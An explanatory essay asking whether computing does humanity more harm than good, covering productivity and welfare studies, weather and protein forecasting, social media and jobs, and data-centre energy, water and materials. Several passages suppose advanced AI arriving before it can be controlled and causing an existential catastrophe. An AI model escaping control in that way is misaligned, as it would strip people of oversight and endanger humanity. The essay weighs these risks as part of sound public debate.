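# Does computing do humanity more harm than good?

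## What would it mean for a whole field to do more harm than good?

Computing is the design, manufacture and use of machines that process information automatically. The early electronic computers of the 1940s calculated the paths of shells and helped to break military codes. Their successors now run much of commerce, communication, transport, farming, science, health care and government. Computing researchers usually describe their work in terms of the good they expect from it, but some have come to doubt that the good outweighs the harm. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) told their own profession in *It's Time to Do Something* that it could "no longer simply assume" a net positive impact on the world. Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that he worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, came to fear that it might end in catastrophe, and asked himself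 whether he should work on science and technology at all. He considered taking his book about neural networks offline.

Researchers concerned with climate and resources argue that computing helps drive growth in production and consumption that the planet cannot sustain. Writers on existential risk argue that faster computers bring dangerous AI sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to control it. Optimists reply that computing makes the rest of the economy more efficient, and that advanced AI could cure diseases and protect humanity from other dangers. They believe that delaying AI would also harm people, and the philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

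### What belongs to computing

Computing includes the research field, the hardware and software industries, and the use of their products. AI is part of computing, but it could also be treated as a separate field. The choice matters a lot because including AI adds both the largest benefits anyone hopes for and the worst harms anyone fears. Email, payroll software and video games may look small by comparison. Excluding AI leaves mostly familiar benefits, such as cheap communication and better record-keeping, and familiar harms from electricity use, mining and waste.

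AI is hard to separate from the rest of computing, however, because it runs on chips, networks and data that the rest of computing supplied. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, want a global ban to cover computational infrastructure as well as AI systems. Anyone who assesses AI separately still has to decide how much of its effect to attribute to the computing that made it possible, and has to apply the same rule to AI's cures as to its dangers.

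The most serious of those dangers concern general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled people. Nielsen uses the common term AGI and defines it slightly more strictly, as a system that can quickly learn to match or beat an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Superintelligence" usually means a system that is far better than people at those tasks.

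Following Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This includes some cases where nobody dies, such as a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow. A war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

### Harm compared with what?

Judging whether computing does net harm requires a baseline, an alternative world to compare with the actual one. Without a baseline, a tally of computing's effects will include benefits that people would have obtained in some other way and harms that would have happened anyway. People arguing about computing use at least three baselines: a world that never had computers, a world where computers improved more slowly, and a world with just as much computing but different uses for it.

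A world without computers is hard to picture, because people would have put something else in their place. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped design the first computerised banking system in the United States, gave an example in an interview with ben-Aaron (1985), *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*. Around 1960, banks faced a growing population that would write many more cheques, so they brought in computers. Without computers, Weizenbaum said, they might have had to decentralise or organise themselves by region, which he called a "social invention". Computerised banks should therefore be compared with reorganised banks, and it is far from clear how good those would have been.

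Even Klaus Haefner, a German information scientist who argued the optimistic side against Weizenbaum in Der Spiegel (1987), saw some appeal in the slower world. He suggested an agreement, like the treaties that limited nuclear arms, to slow computerisation until society had found a humane way to live with it, but thought no majority would vote for such an agreement. The world in which computing has other uses is closest to what many ecological critics want. *Computing Within Limits* (Nardi and colleagues, 2018) asks researchers to turn computing towards long-term well-being instead of economic growth, and does not oppose computers as such.

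Whether smartphones do more harm than good can depend on what they are compared with. Compared with a world that never had computers, a smartphone offers calls from anywhere, maps, payments and remote medical advice, and most owners would probably put up with a lot to keep these. They already do. Hecht and colleagues note that mobile devices have increased road deaths by the thousands. Now suppose that phones had improved at half the speed. People would have had most of the same benefits some years later, while drivers, schools and lawmakers would have had longer to adapt. The faster course was better only if the extra years of use were worth the extra deaths and discarded handsets, which is no longer obvious. Finally, imagine phones with the same chips that last ten years and hold back messages while their owner is driving. Compared with those, today's phones are a poor use of the technology,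 even if they are better than no phones.

None of these baselines is safe. Bostrom makes this point about AI, where he thinks we must choose between risky courses with different hazards. The same is true of computing generally. A world with fewer computers would still have had wars and epidemics, and fewer tools for dealing with them.

### The whole field, or a little more of it

The total effect of computing is how much better or worse off humanity is because computing exists. The marginal effect is how much better or worse off humanity would be with a little more or less computing from now on. The total effect may be a great benefit even if the next increase in chip speed does harm. Nobody today can choose whether computers exist, so assessing the total effect mainly means judging the past. Governments, companies and researchers can still influence the marginal effect.

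A field's past gains are weaker evidence of its marginal effect than one would expect. The philosopher Toby Ord shows why in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines a burst of progress that puts humanity permanently one year ahead in everything, from science to moral norms. Whether that would be good depends on how humanity ends.

Suppose the quality of life in ten successive years is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, a total of 55. A burst of progress removes the first year, so the series begins at 2. If the end comes on a fixed date, as with an asteroid impact, people gain an extra year at level 11 and the total rises to 65. If the end comes from something that humanity invents on reaching level 10, it also comes a year early, so nothing replaces the lost year and the total falls to 54. Historians could document the climb from 1 to 5 perfectly and still not know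 which case they are in. Their data, as Ord puts it, "could thus be entirely moot".

He does not say which ending is more likely, and he does not dispute the claim that progress is better than stasis, which concerns the total effect. His model moves every kind of progress forward together, whereas computing can run ahead of law, institutions and safety research, or help them catch up. Progress in one field can lengthen or shorten humanity's future, as the Forethought essay acknowledges, so his calculations do not apply directly to computing. But the warning still applies that a good record is weak evidence about a danger that has not yet had the chance to occur.

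### More than one future

A judgement about the future has to cover several development paths, meaning possible courses of technology and society over the coming decades or centuries. General AI may arrive and go well, or it may lead to an existential catastrophe. The economy may run into ecological limits and shrink. AI may also level off and leave computing as one useful industry among others. *Computing Within Limits* argues that most computing research assumes a single future, "very much like the present, only more so", even though findings from ecological economics and archaeology make other futures probable.

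Each path needs a probability, and computing may change the probabilities themselves. Let $V_i$ stand for how good path $i$ would be, $p_i$ for its probability on the present course, and $q_i$ for its probability under the baseline. The net effect is then

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,V_i$$

Even a terrible outcome doesn't affect whether computing does more harm than good if it is just as likely without computing. If a supervolcano would destroy civilisation with or without computers, for example, the destruction doesn't count for or against them.

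Suppose, with invented figures, that the present course of computing has a 90% chance of a prosperous world worth 120 and a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. Its expected value is 108. A slower course has a 95% chance of a less prosperous world worth 100 and a 5% chance of the same catastrophe, so its expected value is 95. The present course is better by 13. Comparing only the most likely outcomes would put the advantage at 20 and leave out the added risk of catastrophe.

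Actual estimates of these probabilities are guesses, and informed people disagree widely about them. But leaving the probabilities out is also a guess, because it amounts to giving one path a probability of 100%.

### Whose lives count

The figures of 120 and 100 involve an unstated moral choice, because they could stand for the lives of people now living or of everyone who will ever live. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, whoever they turn out to be.

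Suppose the figures cover only people now living, and we add 10,000 to every path on which humanity survives, for the generations that would follow. The present course is then worth 0.90 × 10,120, or 9,108, and the slower course is worth more, at 0.95 × 10,100, or 9,595. The technology and the risks have not changed, but the present course's extra five percentage points of catastrophe risk now outweigh its added benefits, because a catastrophe would also mean the loss of those later generations.

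Bostrom's two papers show the same split with less arbitrary numbers. In 2026 he took the person-affecting view and assumed that people now alive have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence brings medicine that halts ageing. If $x$ is the chance that launching it kills everyone, the launch raises life expectancy whenever $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, that is, for any risk below about 97%. This result depends heavily on comparing the launch with never building superintelligence. When Bostrom allows a delay for safety work, waiting is often better if the initial risk is high, though usually for less than ten years.

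In 2003 Bostrom had asked what follows if all future lives count equally. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Even then, he considered extinction very important on the person-affecting view, though not enough to override everything else. It would take an average of 40 years from each person alive, a loss he ranked with world poverty and disease.

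### Verdicts on the whole and on parts

Weizenbaum came closer than most to directly judging computing as a whole. His *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) made fun of the kind of essay already typical of the subject, which lists all the good that computers have done and then certain problems they bring. His own view was darker. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes him as writing that, if the measure is the depth of social change, "there has been no computer revolution". He told ben-Aaron that the computer was "a fundamentally conservative force" because it had let banks and other institutions avoid reform. Longreads' *a certain danger lurks there* (2023) excerpts an essay by Ben Tarnoff that goes further, saying Weizenbaum saw a counter-revolution that strengthened repressive power and led people to think of themselves as little more than machines.

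This is a negative judgement of the field's social role, not a calculation that its harms exceed its benefits. Its weakest point is the baseline. Weizenbaum said only that the banks "might" have had to reform, and institutions under strain can also decay. He also used a personal computer himself, and when Der Spiegel asked about it while it was in the workshop for a week, he admitted that he really missed it. This is consistent with his criticism, because a tool can serve each of its users well and still make their society worse.

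Much of the other literature answers parts of the question. Hecht and colleagues hold that "some research in computing does more harm than good", at least when taken in isolation, but this is a claim about projects. Others judge only the environmental side. In *Owning Computing's Environmental Impact*, Andrew Chien, writing as editor-in-chief of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, called it a "conceit" to believe that efficiency makes computing's environmental impact a net positive. The manifesto *Climate Change*, from a March 2025 workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, also says that computing contributes to environmental harm under current circumstances. The research community behind *Computing Within Limits* is still active, and *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026) reviews its papers from 2015 to 2025.

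Writers on existential risk have also assessed computing one part at a time. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports his conclusion that more hardware "seems bad, on the impersonal perspective". *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) concedes that quantum computers might help to find better medicines and more sustainable materials, and that halting technology could be dangerous because humanity needs it against existing threats. But it gives risks much more weight than benefits, because humanity would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

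For AI, there is at least a count of researchers' opinions. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) reviewed the research and classed studies as positive or negative about AI's expected effects. It found that 55% of studies on income and 51% of those on health were positive, while 57% of studies on inequality and 65% of those on existential risk were negative. These percentages can't show whether AI does more good than harm, because they count studies and don't measure the size of the effects. Even if most studies are right about higher incomes, extinction could outweigh that benefit if a single study predicting it is also right.

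## What has computing done for people's lives so far?

Economists have measured computing's benefits mainly through productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work, because living standards depend heavily on it in the long run. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite an estimate that information technology accounts for more than a third of productivity growth since 1974.

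### Computing's share of growth

Figures like this come from growth accounting. Economists measure how fast output per hour has grown, then work out how much of the growth came from better-qualified workers and how much from workers having more equipment. They weight each type of equipment by its share of national income, on the assumption that a firm pays roughly what a machine adds to its output. The growth left over is a residual called total factor productivity, as Reed College's *Case of the Day* explains. The computers that firms use count as equipment, while progress in making computers shows up in the residual, because the same factories turn out more computing power each year.

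Computing's contribution to productivity growth is clearest in the late 1990s. US output per hour grew by 1.53% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.57% a year from 1996 to 1999. Firms' growing stock of IT equipment accounted for 0.45 percentage points of this 1.04-point increase in the growth rate, and faster progress in making computers and chips accounted for another 0.26. Together, these account for about two-thirds of the increase.

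The productivity boom outlasted the rush to buy computers. In *Explaining a Productive Decade*, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) confirmed that IT was central to the boom before 2000 but found that it mattered less afterwards, when firms were restructuring and cutting costs. Around 2005 productivity growth fell back to roughly its rate before the boom, although chips kept improving and smartphones were about to appear.

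Without computers, people would probably have lost less than a third of past growth. Growth accounting counts what computers added, but without them firms would have spent the money on something else, or reorganised themselves, as Weizenbaum thought the banks might have done. Economists can't tell from the accounts what those alternatives would have been worth.

For AI, even the basic productivity figures are ambiguous. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarises the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's case in the Financial Times. Statisticians revised US job growth down by about 403,000 positions while the economy grew by 3.7% in the fourth quarter, so fewer workers than expected produced a lot more. But the data are noisy, and spending on AI infrastructure could explain the growth even if AI hasn't made anyone more productive. Brynjolfsson also co-founded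 an AI consulting firm.

### Benefits that cost nothing

The figures after 2005 may be weak partly because many of the new services were free. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what a country produces at market prices, so a free service adds little to it and can even reduce it when it replaces a paid one. Brynjolfsson (2025) gives the example of photography. People took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from 50 cents to nothing. On those figures, yearly spending on photos fell by $40 billion even though people took twenty times as many.

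Economists try to measure such gains as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. To estimate it for Facebook, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered each person in a representative sample of US users a single sum between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month. They picked one respondent in 200 at random and carried out that person's choice, paying those who had accepted only after checking that they had stayed off. Because the sums varied, the researchers could work out how many users would accept each one. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure that the value had fallen.

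The same economists also asked nearly 65,000 people about giving up a whole category of service for a year. This time the offers were hypothetical, and the sums were much larger. In 2017 the median amount people said they would accept was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps and $322 for social media.

Together, the first three come to almost $30,000, close to the median personal income in the United States at the time, so the typical respondent would supposedly have wanted a second income to live without them. More likely, people pictured being the only one to lose the services. Someone without email in an office that runs on it may lose their job, but if nobody there had email, the office would go back to memos and the telephone. The experiments measure how much one person would lose by dropping out of a world full of computers, which can be far more than the average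 loss if nobody had them.

Larger studies have similar problems. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) valued ten digital goods in 13 countries at over $2.5 trillion a year. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* notes that all 39,717 participants were Facebook users, whom the team reached through the company's survey system.

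The gains look smaller when economists add them to growth. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2019) estimates that counting Facebook would have raised US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) treats free content as bartered for people's attention to advertising and marketing. Including it adds 0.09 points a year to growth from 1995 to 2022 and 0.22 points from 2022 to 2025. Nakamura and colleagues think AI probably explains the increase. Productivity growth slowed by more than one point a year after the boom, so free services can account for only a small part of the slowdown.

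Some people already value AI chatbots highly, but most value them very little. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) found in *What is Generative AI Worth?* that US users in March 2026 would want an average of $124.50 to give up all generative AI tools for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users gives $172 billion a year, most of which comes from the minority who value the tools highly. This total could be too low, because the study capped valuations at $500 even though 12% of respondents had refused that amount, or too high, because the offers were hypothetical. An update by Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the annual total at $183 billion as of July 2026, with more users but a slightly lower value per user.

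### Weather forecasts and proteins

Some benefits of computing, such as more accurate weather forecasts, can be measured without asking people what they would pay for them. Three-day temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, were off by an average of 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the agency's computing power was associated with errors about a third of a degree smaller.

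Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how the air in each affects its neighbours. Smaller blocks capture mountains and storms better, but halving their length, width and height takes eight times as much computation. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how much small measurement errors could affect the forecast.

Differences in computing power explain 94% of the variation in the three-day forecast error, but this correlation alone doesn't show that computing reduced the error. Any two things that improve steadily for 45 years will correlate, and better satellites and more weather stations could also have helped. Thompson and colleagues reply that NOAA tests the link directly by giving a model more computing time than a routine forecast allows and checking whether the result improves. Such tests show that computing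 power helps, but they don't establish that its share of the improvement is as high as 94%.

Better weather forecasts save lives. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, studied US deaths over twelve years and found that more people died when the forecast had been too mild. They estimate that making forecasts another 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. NOAA's three-day error has already fallen by about half, though that improvement could be saving more or fewer lives than the estimate for a future one.

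Without computers, forecasters would still have had the telegraph and weather maps, but they could hardly have used numerical models. Thompson and colleagues quote an estimate that solving even the earliest models by hand would have required 204,800 people. With computers that improved more slowly, forecasts would have been less accurate. NOAA's computing power grew by about 48% a year. If it had grown by about 22% a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the agency would have had roughly its mid-1990s computing power in 2017, and the tenfold rule suggests an error of about 4.3 degrees instead of 3.0. That loss of accuracy is real, but much smaller than the loss from having no numerical forecasts.

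Computers help biologists predict how a protein, a chain of small units, folds into the shape that determines what it does in the body. A moderately sized protein could have 10<sup>300</sup> possible shapes, so nobody can check them one by one. Researchers score predictions from 0 to 100 by how well they match the shape found in the laboratory, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 6.7 points. This estimate is less certain than the one for weather, because Thompson and colleagues went through around 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five models. Predicting a protein's shape accurately is also only an early step towards developing a medicine.

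The same study shows how a benefit of computing can also cause harm elsewhere. At BP, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 43-percentage-point rise in the success rate of exploratory offshore drilling, after accounting for the depletion of easy oil. Each of the four large oil companies in the study had a more powerful supercomputer than the one NOAA used for national weather forecasts. Drilling fewer dry wells saves money and prevents some local damage, but it also makes fossil fuels easier to extract.

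### Social media and jobs

Surveys of how much money people would accept to give up a service don't measure harms to other people, or harms that users don't notice or can't resist. Loss of privacy is both. Someone who wants $48 to leave Facebook may not know what the company has collected about them, and their friends appear in their photos and contact lists whether or not those friends agreed.

Addictive design is easier to test, because researchers can pay people to stop and see how they feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with family and friends and reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, about enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. They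 also knew less about the news but held less polarised political views, so the effect on public debate was mixed. Afterwards they valued Facebook less, which suggests the payment surveys overstate what it is worth to people.

*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu et al., 2025), however, pooled ten studies and found that giving up social media had no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. The average effect is probably small, but social media could still seriously harm some users.

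Another experiment suggests that some of TikTok's harm comes from other people using it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. The usual method would record a benefit of $59 per student, even though students on average would have preferred TikTok to be gone.

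The evidence on jobs is newer, because chatbots spread so fast. Nearly 40% of US adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026). *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had also fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible drop in total employment.

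Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young Canadians were also having trouble getting jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak labour market could explain that pattern, and perhaps some of the gap in other countries. So far the studies point to fewer openings for beginners in some occupations, but not to mass unemployment. In a March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, about a fifth of chatbot users thought it at least somewhat likely that automation would take their job.

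### From past gains to future ones

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the early web-browser company Netscape, draws the most confident conclusion from this kind of record. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep supplying it. He expects free markets to direct the technology well. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023) highlights his vision of 50 billion people settling other planets, and Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, objects to the politics behind it.

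In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. To defend this view, an optimist like Andreessen would have to establish the facts, present or future, and the values to judge them by. He would also have to show that good prevails by those values and that technology is a large part of the reason.

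The facts about computing's past are fairly well established. An optimist can also avoid many disputes about values by pointing to gains on several at once, such as safety, knowledge and income. Danaher considers the objection that people soon get used to improvements and want more. He thinks this may be true of satisfaction, but it doesn't apply to everything. For example, people saved by a storm warning are still alive even if they now take such warnings for granted.

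The technology premise is harder to apply to computing alone. Danaher asks whether good prevails overall, and rejects a definition based on comparison with other possible worlds because the answer would depend on which world is chosen. But judging whether computing does net harm requires such a comparison. Good could prevail today mainly because of vaccines and clean water, even if computers had made things slightly worse. So someone could accept techno-optimism as Danaher defines it and still think that computing does more harm than good.

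Predictions are the weakest part of the case. Danaher calls the objection that nobody can know the technological future "in a sense, unassailable", although it also counts against confident pessimists. He gives up strong techno-optimism and defends a modest version, which holds that good may prevail if people choose the right goals and build institutions to pursue them, and that believing this makes them more likely to try. His argument gives people a reason to make the effort but doesn't estimate how likely good is to prevail.

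*The Techno-Realist Manifesto* traces overconfidence to "horizon bias", the tendency to think that whatever experts can imagine technology doing is nearly within reach. Past successes such as the eradication of smallpox encourage this bias. Measurements of progress in computing also give reason for caution. Thompson and colleagues found that steady gains in forecasting, protein research and other fields required exponential increases in computing power. Those increases were affordable while chips kept getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law. As that pace slows, improving temperature forecasts by another third of a degree could cost ten times as much as the last such improvement.

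A better method can overcome the problem, at least for a while. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from an AI system that learns from data. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the system's errors are 5 to 15% smaller than those of the centre's physics-based model for most variables. A tenfold increase in computing power used to reduce a three-degree error by about 10%. The AI system still underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones, and the centre still needs the physics-based model for fine detail. Extrapolating the old trend would have missed this advance, so extrapolation is as risky for pessimists as for optimists.

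Even if computing keeps improving, its benefits depend on what people use it for. Danaher points out that markets select profitable ideas, which only roughly coincide with ideas that are good for people. Democracies, scientific institutions and regulators apply other tests, but he thinks none of them specifically selects the ideas that make good prevail.

Andreessen replies that innovators keep very little of the value they create. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use an estimate of 2.2%, with the rest going to consumers. If that is right, companies seeking profit have mostly benefited their customers. The weather and protein results show that public agencies and scientists can also use computing power for purposes other than profit. But the 2.2% estimate describes how the gains from innovation are divided, and doesn't show that every profitable product produces a gain. For example, students valued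 their TikTok accounts at $59 each but would have paid to get rid of the platform altogether.

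## Does computing make climate change and resource shortages worse on balance?

Making, running and discarding computing equipment uses energy, water and materials, and produces emissions and waste. Computing also indirectly changes emissions or resource use elsewhere in the economy, for example by reducing business flights or increasing oil drilling. Researchers know roughly how large the direct footprint is. The indirect effects may be larger, but researchers disagree even about whether they help or hurt on balance.

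### Making, running and discarding the machines

The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that information and communication technology causes 2 to 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, about as much as aviation. World emissions are somewhat above 50 billion tonnes a year, so that is roughly one to two billion tonnes.

A phone uses little electricity, so most of its lifetime emissions usually come from mining, refining metals and running chip factories. A server runs day and night, so its electricity usually causes more emissions than its manufacture, unless the power is clean. Discarded equipment adds little carbon, but it can leak mercury, arsenic and lead.

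Whether a device saves emissions can depend on how much its owner uses it. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites a comparison in which one Kindle e-reader causes as much CO2 as 115 printed books. By that figure, the e-reader saves emissions only if it replaces more than 115 printed books.

Estimates of the sector's share differ partly because researchers draw its boundary in different places, and only some include televisions or cryptocurrency mining. Researchers also have to decide how much of the supply chain to count. A laptop's footprint should include the electricity that the chip factory used, but it could also include building the factory and mining the copper for its cables. Often researchers have to stop earlier than they would like because they lack data. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, doesn't publish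 detailed data on its suppliers or its internal processes, and Luccioni and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully assess the footprint of those chips.

Companies report their emissions in three "scopes": the fuel they burn themselves (scope 1), the electricity they buy (scope 2), and everything else, including their suppliers' emissions and their customers' use of their products (scope 3). World Benchmarking Alliance's *Greening Digital Companies 2026* (2026) examines all three for 200 leading digital companies, and The Guardian Nigeria's *Digital companies emit 301m tonnes of carbon as AI drives energy surge* gives the total as 301 million tonnes. That is far below ITU's range for the whole sector, but it leaves out smaller firms, and any such total depends heavily on which scopes it includes. Adding up all three scopes for every company would count some emissions twice, because gas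 that a chipmaker burns falls under scope 1 for the chipmaker and scope 3 for the phone company it supplies.

Renewable power contracts can change a company's reported emissions even more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre uses one terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year from a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, causing 400,000 tonnes of CO2 emissions. If the owner has renewable contracts covering 90% of that power, it can report 40,000 tonnes, even if the wind farm is in another region and the data centre runs on gas whenever the wind drops. Luccioni and colleagues cite an analysis that put the real emissions of large technology companies' data centres more than 600% above the reported ones. A contract lowers world emissions only if it pays for a wind farm that nobody would have built otherwise, which is hard to prove.

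### Data centres and AI

The most widely used figures for data centres' electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That was about 1.7% of the world total, which IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. In April the agency expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world total. Its November outlook puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

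Data centres' share of emissions is smaller than their share of electricity use, because cars, boilers and factories burn a lot of fuel without using electricity. The IEA's *AI and climate change*, from 2025, attributes about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year to data centres' electricity, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. This figure leaves out emissions from backup generators, chip factories and making the steel and cement in the buildings.

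The agency now expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Electricity use would double over the same period, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15%. In 2030, gas would supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70% in the European Union.

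Figures for AI alone are harder to find, because many data centres also run email and video. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. AI accounts for three-quarters of the expected growth in data centres' electricity use, according to InternetUA's *Викиди вуглецю від дата-центрів для ШІ зростуть на 70% до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Guardian. Together, these projections imply that AI used roughly 175 TWh in 2025, a little over a third of the data-centre total and 0.6% of the world's electricity. If its power was as clean as the average data centre's, AI caused about 75 million tonnes of CO2, or 0.2% of emissions from burning fuel. This is a rough inference from two reports that may define AI's share differently.

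Asking an AI a few text questions a day uses very little energy. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and the IEA calculates that if simple AI answers replaced all ordinary internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple answer. Energy use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025 despite these efficiency gains.

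Technology companies' own reports also show rising emissions. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though it had improved its efficiency and bought more renewable power. Microsoft reported a rise of 29% since 2020.

World emissions of CO2 may have peaked in 2025, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, but the planet is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Data centres are one of the few sectors whose emissions the IEA expects to rise by 2030, along with road transport and aviation. A 70% rise in data centres' emissions from 180 million tonnes would add about 126 million tonnes, less than 0.4% of what the world now emits from burning fuel. That is too little to reverse a worldwide decline, but other sectors would have to cut that much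 more to reach the same target.

### Water, minerals, waste and memory chips

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft's water consumption rose by 34% between 2021 and 2022, to more than 1.7 billion gallons, or about 6.4 million cubic metres. They also cite an estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, consumed half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 queries. This figure is probably too high for newer systems, which need far less energy for a simple answer. Worldwide totals are a poor guide to the harm because water shortages are local. A data centre beside a large river may do little damage, while the same building above a shrinking aquifer could leave farmers short of water. Its owner could cool it with air instead, but that usually takes more electricity.

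Computing hardware needs metals such as copper, cobalt, tungsten, gallium and germanium. According to a study that Luccioni and colleagues cite, 54% of technology-critical materials come from Indigenous or peasant land and 62% from drought-prone areas. Electric cars, batteries and power lines need many of the same metals, so computing is responsible for only part of the damage from mining them. Computing also competes with clean energy for these metals, and a copper shortage would delay new power lines as well as data centres.

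The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, and formal schemes collected and recycled only about 22% of it. Much of the rest ends up in landfills, often in developing countries. The total includes fridges and washing machines, so it overstates computing's share. Luccioni and colleagues cite another estimate that AI could add 1.2 to 5 million tonnes by 2030. AI chips can last about five years, but companies often replace them sooner because newer ones are faster.

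AI data centres have also made memory chips scarce for everyone else. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. The market researcher IDC says that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available memory capacity (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14%. It forecasts 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Selling fewer phones reduces mining and waste, but the people who go without are mostly those who can afford only the cheapest ones.

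### How computing saves energy elsewhere

Software can often reduce the energy needed to provide the same service. According to the IEA, optimised heating and ventilation can save around 10% of the energy a building uses, and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5 to 10% more efficient. Computers help engineers design lighter cars and search for better battery materials. Satellite images and AI can reveal methane leaks from gas wells, so that companies can repair them sooner.

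Better forecasts of wind and sunshine let grid operators keep fewer fossil-fuel plants on standby. Sensors and software can also show how much power a line can safely carry at a given moment, which is more on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one. The IEA estimates that such tools could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity without new lines, according to e-mc2.gr's *AI Surge Could Mean Grid Strain or Gain, Depending on Policy*.

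Video calls save energy when they replace flights or car journeys, but not when people still make the same trips. Luccioni and colleagues point out that people who work from home may want bigger homes, which take more energy to build and heat. If their employers keep the old office open, that cancels some of the energy saved by not commuting.

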